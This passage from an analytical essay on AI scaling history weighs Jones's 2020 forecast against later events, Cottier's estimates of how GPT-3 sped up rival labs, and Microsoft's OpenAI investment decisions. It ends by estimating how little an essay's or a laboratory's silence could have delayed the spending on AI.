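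A shortage of chips also contributed to the pause in pretraining growth in 2025. Transformer reports that companies had run out. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also had to serve its users and run experiments, so it could hardly spare two-fifths of its chips for a single model when another way to improve took less compute. By 2026 it was scaling up again, and PC Gamer reports plans to bring another 400,000 chips online after Astra.

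The gains from reasoning resemble the older hardware overhang more than a spending overhang. Companies already had the chips and strong base models, but lacked a good method for getting more out of them. Progress sped up within months after OpenAI found one. More spending alone could not have produced that speed-up in 2020.

### Jones's claims about a 1,000-fold model

Jones thought the key question was whether a model at 1,000 times GPT-3's scale would be "obviously superior to humans over a wide range of economic activities". Grok 3 reached that scale in February 2025. That October, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on only 2.5% of projects, which is clear evidence that the answer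 to Jones's question was no.

A year later it was much less clear. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 matched or beat professionals on about two projects in five. That is a huge economic change in 13 months, though not yet obvious superiority over a wide range of work.

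Part of the rise may come from the way small errors compound, as janus described. If a project had 20 parts and one poor part ruined it, a model could go from succeeding on 21% of projects to 41% by raising its success rate on each part from 92.5% to 95.7%. A client who needs finished projects would still notice the doubling.

Jones had expected growth to slow sharply if a 1,000-fold model was not clearly better than humans. Instead, investors put in far more money, because models that were merely useful attracted customers and because a believable prospect of models better than humans was enough to persuade investors.

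Jones was right about the source of the money. Companies paid for the growth mostly from revenue, private investors and debt, and no government had to fund a programme on the scale of Apollo. The amounts are still well short of what Jones imagined. The whole industry spends nearly $1 trillion a year on chips and buildings, a little under 1% of the world's output. The largest single training run probably cost about a thousandth of that.

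Jones's "even more extreme path" was a model that could design better algorithms and hardware. METR found evidence of something like this at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

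A doubling in the pace of research at one company falls far short of the economic growth that Jones associated with this path. The world economy would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, and it has been growing by about 3%. Progress also still depends on how much people choose to spend and how long construction takes. Epoch AI finds that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. AI that finds better algorithms can get more out of the chips already installed, but a laboratory that wants a much larger training run still has to wait for construction.

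## What set off the spending, and what silence could have bought

Jones thought companies would pay for much larger models once their executives believed in them. The executives did come to believe in them, though it took years, and some have since explained their reasons under oath. They seem to have changed their minds mostly because of working models and competitors' products, so keeping the argument private would probably have prevented little of the spending.

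### Nine case studies

In 2022, Ben Cottier did a study for Rethink Priorities on how the ability to build a model like GPT-3 spread from OpenAI to other developers. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had experience with large language models. Seven of the nine models counted as "GPT-3-like", meaning they predict text, use all their parameters on every token, and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train.

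The main obstacle was compute, which made up about 87% of what a typical project spent on compute and salaries combined. Cottier was fairly confident that nobody had built such a model without backing from a company worth more than $10 million. The second obstacle was a shortage of experienced engineers. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up other developers the most, ahead of donated computing and free software for training across many chips.

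Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data, but Rethink Priorities concludes that they lacked insight into how useful these models were and how predictably the models improved with size. This is the best outside support for Jones's diagnosis, because its author asked people in the field.

It still rests on a few conversations. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to reach GPT-3's scale before OpenAI did, but she couldn't say whether it would have been a priority. Not making it a priority isn't quite the same as lacking insight. Turc also described Google as very sceptical of putting generative models even into internal products, and a company that won't use such models has little reason to pay for a giant one, even if it understands scaling laws well.

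Developers in East Asia moved quickly. The South Korean internet company Naver announced HyperCLOVA in 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper, and Cottier knew of no earlier public announcement of a GPT-3-like model by another developer. A year was more than enough time to build one, so Cottier thought that Naver and those who followed had probably started after GPT-3 came out. GPT-3 also made up a larger share of Google searches in China than anywhere else, about three times the share in South Korea and nine times the share in the United States. Few people in China can use Google, though, so the Chinese figure comes from an unusual group. Interested developers also still needed compute. PanGu-α, a Chinese model with 200 billion parameters and support from a government-sponsored laboratory, seems to have fallen short because its developers didn't train it for long enough.

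### Eleven months early, six months faster

Cottier estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months before people in the field would have expected a model like it, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three rough estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in the training compute of typical models | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
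| The same trend, allowing for leading models about ten times above it | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's impression | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The first row accounts for most of the 11-month average, even though Cottier recognised that a trend for typical models is a poor guide to when the most expensive one will appear. Without that row, the average is about five months. Google's Meena had used about a third of GPT-3's compute four months earlier, which is another reason to prefer a lower estimate.

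Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both Google and DeepMind by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. Cottier started from the 11 months and adjusted that figure after hearing from people who had worked on such models. One thought GPT-3 had led other laboratories to scale up about a year early. Turc said it was impressive engineering but not a surprise. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, said that DeepMind colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, for use in alignment research, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

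Cottier admitted knowing almost nothing about what either company had been planning. Rethink Priorities also warns that the study generalises from a few cases in one narrow field and that many of its conclusions rest on intuition. Six months is therefore a reasonable, informed guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

Cottier couldn't tell whether the push came from gossip between laboratories, from the paper or from the excitement that followed. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about four months after users' demonstrations had made GPT-3 famous. That timing fits the idea that the demonstrations prompted the spending, but it also fits a decision in June by people who had read the paper, since a training run that size takes months to prepare.

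### Second thoughts

Branwen's recollections support the view that demonstrations of GPT-3 set off the spending. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022, Branwen recalls that the GPT-3 paper met "no fanfare and much scoffing" at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on tests. Within half a year, samples from the API had been impressing people for months, and researchers were saying they had expected it all along. By 2022, the usual complaint was that scaling was too obvious to be interesting.

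Even then, Branwen thought that most researchers had no interest in scaling and that many were hostile to it. The wrong person in the wrong job could still stop a large project. This matters when reading Cottier's averages, because a handful of managers made these decisions, and one of them could have changed a date by a year.

Jones had looked back sooner, in April 2021, when a reader asked about the missing 100-fold projects. Jones replied that reality had "substantially undershot" the post's fears. A 100-fold increase within 18 months now looked very unlikely, though Jones still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold one. (Google's PaLM, a year later, reached about eightfold.)

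Jones had overestimated both how readily executives would pay and how many other people would drop what they were doing to work on AI safety. If readers who already worried about AI didn't change their plans, executives who had never worried about it were unlikely to spend a billion dollars. That undermines the case for silence, but also the case for warning, which depends on people acting on what they read.

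Jones was missing some important information, though. DeepMind had finished Gopher four months before this exchange but did not announce it until December 2021. And according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, Microsoft had agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, but did not disclose this until January 2023. Microsoft had therefore been persuaded to spend at about the time Jones concluded that persuading someone with a budget was so hard. The money was for the whole company rather than one training run, and nothing suggests that Jones's post influenced the investment.

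### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft is the best-documented case because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, over OpenAI's move away from being a non-profit, made hundreds of internal messages public. GeekWire read more than 200 of the documents. Many were exhibits that Musk's side chose to support its claims, so they give an incomplete picture.

In 2017 OpenAI wanted a huge amount of computing power to build a system that could beat the best human players of the video game *Dota 2*. Musk, then still at OpenAI, asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers, and Altman followed up by promising "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". A Microsoft executive calculated the cost and called it a "non-starter", and Microsoft turned OpenAI down.

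Attitudes were no warmer in early 2018. TechCentral.ie quotes Nadella as writing, "I can't tell what research they are doing", even though Musk was telling everyone that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough in AGI. Microsoft's head of AI research had visited and seen no sign of one. Musk and Altman were famous and could put their case directly to the chief executive, which Jones could not, but they still did not persuade him.

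A year later Microsoft invested $1 billion. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, described what had changed in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019, published in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Scott had been "highly dismissive" while the leading laboratories competed at games. Then they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Microsoft took about six months to train its own version of BERT-Large, which has only 340 million parameters, even though Google had supplied the template. Meanwhile, Google had a year to put BERT into products and move on to bigger models.

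Scott could already see the results in Google's products. Search had jumped ten percentage points on one of the question-answering measures that Microsoft tracked, and Gmail's auto-complete was getting "scarily good". He "got very, very worried" as he worked out how far behind Microsoft was.

Nadella forwarded this email to the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, calling it a "very good email" that explained why he wanted the deal. It helped release a billion dollars, and is probably the closest thing on record to the essay that Jones's critics feared. But Nadella already wanted to invest, Scott was one of his most senior colleagues, and the most alarming evidence was Microsoft's own failure, which no outside essayist could have known about.

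Scott and Hood then asked the board for the money. GeekWire reports from the 2026 trial that Scott argued partly that a customer doing AI research at the largest scale would show Microsoft what it needed to build for Azure, its cloud-computing business. Google already had that advantage in-house. Hood expected the real profit to come from selling computing to OpenAI. Belief in language models also played a part, since Nadella testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on them more promising than other approaches. But Microsoft could have justified much of the investment without expecting a model 100 times larger to transform the economy.

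Gates heard all these arguments and still objected. He wanted Microsoft to develop AI itself. Nadella recalled in a 2025 interview that Gates warned him, "you're going to burn this billion dollars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*).

It took a demonstration to impress Gates. The New York Times' *Ego, Fear and Money* describes a dinner at which he told people from OpenAI that he doubted language models could work, and that he would stay sceptical until one could do something that took critical thinking, such as passing an advanced school biology exam. Five months later they brought him GPT-4. It got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right, and Gates sat up in his chair with his eyes wide open. He was as well placed as almost anyone to follow an argument about computing, and he had heard this one from very well-informed people, but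 he still waited for the exam result.

Microsoft, one of the three companies in Jones's calculation, had put a billion dollars into OpenAI a year before Jones's July 2020 post. That bought it a stake in a research company and a large cloud customer, so this was not yet the giant training run Jones had in mind. But Microsoft had already partly made the decision that Jones feared an essay might provoke, and it had done so because it feared Google.

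### Revenue and ChatGPT

Microsoft attached more conditions as the sums grew. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that the goal people at the company mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that revenue before making the next investment of up to $10 billion.

A hundred million dollars is 1% of $10 billion, so the target can't have been about getting the money back. It was a test of whether customers would pay. Microsoft was hoping for far more later. Its planning documents from early 2023 aimed for a $92 billion return on about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If the only alternative was losing everything, Microsoft would break even with a chance of success of

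13 ÷ 92 ≈ 14%

before allowing for the years it would have to wait. The readers who discussed Jones's post in 2020 had used the same reasoning with rounder numbers. By 2022 Microsoft had a product and paying customers to help it judge the odds.

Jones had compared the price of a training run with a company's whole budget, which leaves out competition for chips within the company. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so its own AI teams had to work with less computing power than they needed. GeekWire reports that he called the decision a "one-way door".

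Actual revenue lagged far behind spending. A Microsoft executive put the company's total OpenAI-related spending, including data centres, at "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026. Direct revenue from the partnership had reached about $9.5 billion by March 2025. Expected revenue drove the spending, and real customers made that expectation easier to believe.

The boom began before ChatGPT. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and negotiations over the $10 billion deal had begun that summer. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Altman described it as a "research preview" of existing technology, and it reached 100 million users within two months. In January he told Nadella that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who had tried to sign up. The deal closed the same month.

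ChatGPT probably mattered more to everyone else. In a note added later to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen calls it a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the large companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain with DeepMind and ordered the combined lab to build a competitor, Gemini. In 2022 Branwen had predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and in the note he calls this the essay's most important wrong prediction. Branwen is an outsider to Google, but his account fits what Turc said about the company's caution. Google had PaLM months before ChatGPT came out, and ChatGPT gave it a strong reason to turn such models into products.

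Branwen thinks nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw this, because ordinary people don't know in advance what will convince them. If he is right, anyone who hoped to control the pace of spending was wrong to focus on which arguments to publish.

Public statements did play a role once the product was out. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis traces the excitement through company websites, interviews and blog posts by prominent technology figures, and New York Times articles. He finds that well-placed promoters and an excited press reinforced each other's enthusiasm. The promoters were people like Altman, whose chatbot readers could try.

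The largest training runs grew at roughly the same rate after ChatGPT as before it. ChatGPT's effect is clearer in the number of companies that joined in and their total spending on data centres.

### What a commentator's silence could have bought

These dates allow a rough estimate of what Jones would have achieved by saying nothing. Start with Cottier's guess that GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by six months, or about 183 days, and suppose that an essay supplied 1% of that push:

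183 days × 0.01 ≈ 2 days

If the essay supplied 10%, it brought the two laboratories forward by about 18 days. Nobody has measured the essay's share, and Cottier's interval is wide, so it is worth trying other values:

| How far GPT-3 sped up its rivals | Essay's share 1% | Essay's share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 6 months | 2 days | 18 days |
| 18 months | 5 days | 55 days |

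A share of 10% seems far too high for a post that appeared after public interest in GPT-3 had peaked, on a site that few executives read. Cottier estimated that the lack of published training code delayed Meta's copy of GPT-3 by about two weeks. It seems unlikely that the post's few pages of arithmetic sped up Google by more than that.

The made-up figures in the case for silence give a similar result. In that example, one essay raised the chance of a great leap by 0.35 percentage points. A 100-fold jump would have put a model about three years ahead of the trend, and 0.35% of three years is about four days. But those four days are an average of a very small chance of a three-year advance and a very large chance of none, so they don't show the sudden leap that Jones feared.

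Even two days may be too high an estimate. Another writer might soon have made the same argument. Speeding up Google and DeepMind also would not necessarily have sped up the world's most advanced model by as much, since GPT-4 was trained by OpenAI, which was already convinced of the value of scale. If only a quarter of the rivals' gain carried over to OpenAI, for instance through competition, the estimate would fall from two days to half a day.

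Some of the delay might not have lasted, either. Branwen said in 2022 that delays caused by individuals or a weak economy weren't too serious, because developers could make up for them later as long as hardware kept improving, "creating an overhang". By the same reasoning, a company that started two days late because nobody had sent it an essay could presumably catch up.

Whether two days matter depends on what people would do with them. Suppose 300 people work full-time on AI safety (an invented number). Two more days for all of them add up to

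300 × 2 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.6 years of one person's work

so Jones's post would make up for the lost time if it led one reader to spend two years on AI safety who otherwise would not have. If the essay's share was 10%, it would need to inspire about 15 years of work. Jones knew of no such reader and had personally changed careers because of GPT-3, not because of an essay. This sum also leaves out governments, which could use extra time too, though probably not two days of it.

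### What a laboratory's silence could buy

OpenAI was in a very different position, because it held the result itself and could have delayed other developers by withholding it. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had never published GPT-3 or the scaling laws, another developer would have found one or the other in about six months, again with an interval of 1 to 18 months. Cottier based this guess on the estimate of how far GPT-3 sped up its rivals, so it isn't separate evidence.

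OpenAI may have delayed the GPT-3 paper by less than the four months Cottier estimated. Cottier assumed that training ended in October 2019, but GeekWire reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer that it and Microsoft completed within six months of their July 2019 deal. If the machine was ready only near the end of that period, OpenAI had much less time to hold back the result.

DeepMind seems to have waited longer. It published Gopher a year after training it, and Cottier thought the paper could have come out nine months sooner. Irving said DeepMind withheld the model itself to limit the spread of things that could cause harm "if not aligned further".

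Withholding a method can matter as much as withholding a model. Cottier estimated that DeepMind's later discovery about balancing model size and text, the one behind Chinchilla, cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a threefold saving is worth

ln(3) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 0.7 years

or about eight months of growth to any rival that hadn't found it. The rival might well have found it sooner, so eight months is an upper limit. Cottier suggested that the leading developers discuss such disclosures in private, and gave these talks a 20% chance of keeping one insight of that importance unpublished each year.

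Smaller groups can also hold back, but doing so may achieve very little. In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest model of its kind that anyone could freely download. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) considered whether releasing it might speed up AI capabilities and judged the risk worth taking. Some members said one reason they stopped at 20 billion parameters was to avoid a race. In its own history of the period, EleutherAI gives more weight to the chip shortage and to several leaders leaving for paid jobs. Three months after the release, Meta opened its 175-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3 to researchers.

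Silence also had a drawback for OpenAI that Jones did not face. OpenAI needed far more computing than it could pay for, and Microsoft's messages suggest that promises alone would not get it. Microsoft wanted to see working models and paying customers. OpenAI could delay a paper by a few months, but if it had hidden GPT-3 altogether, it would have had no API to sell and no $100 million to show Microsoft in 2022.
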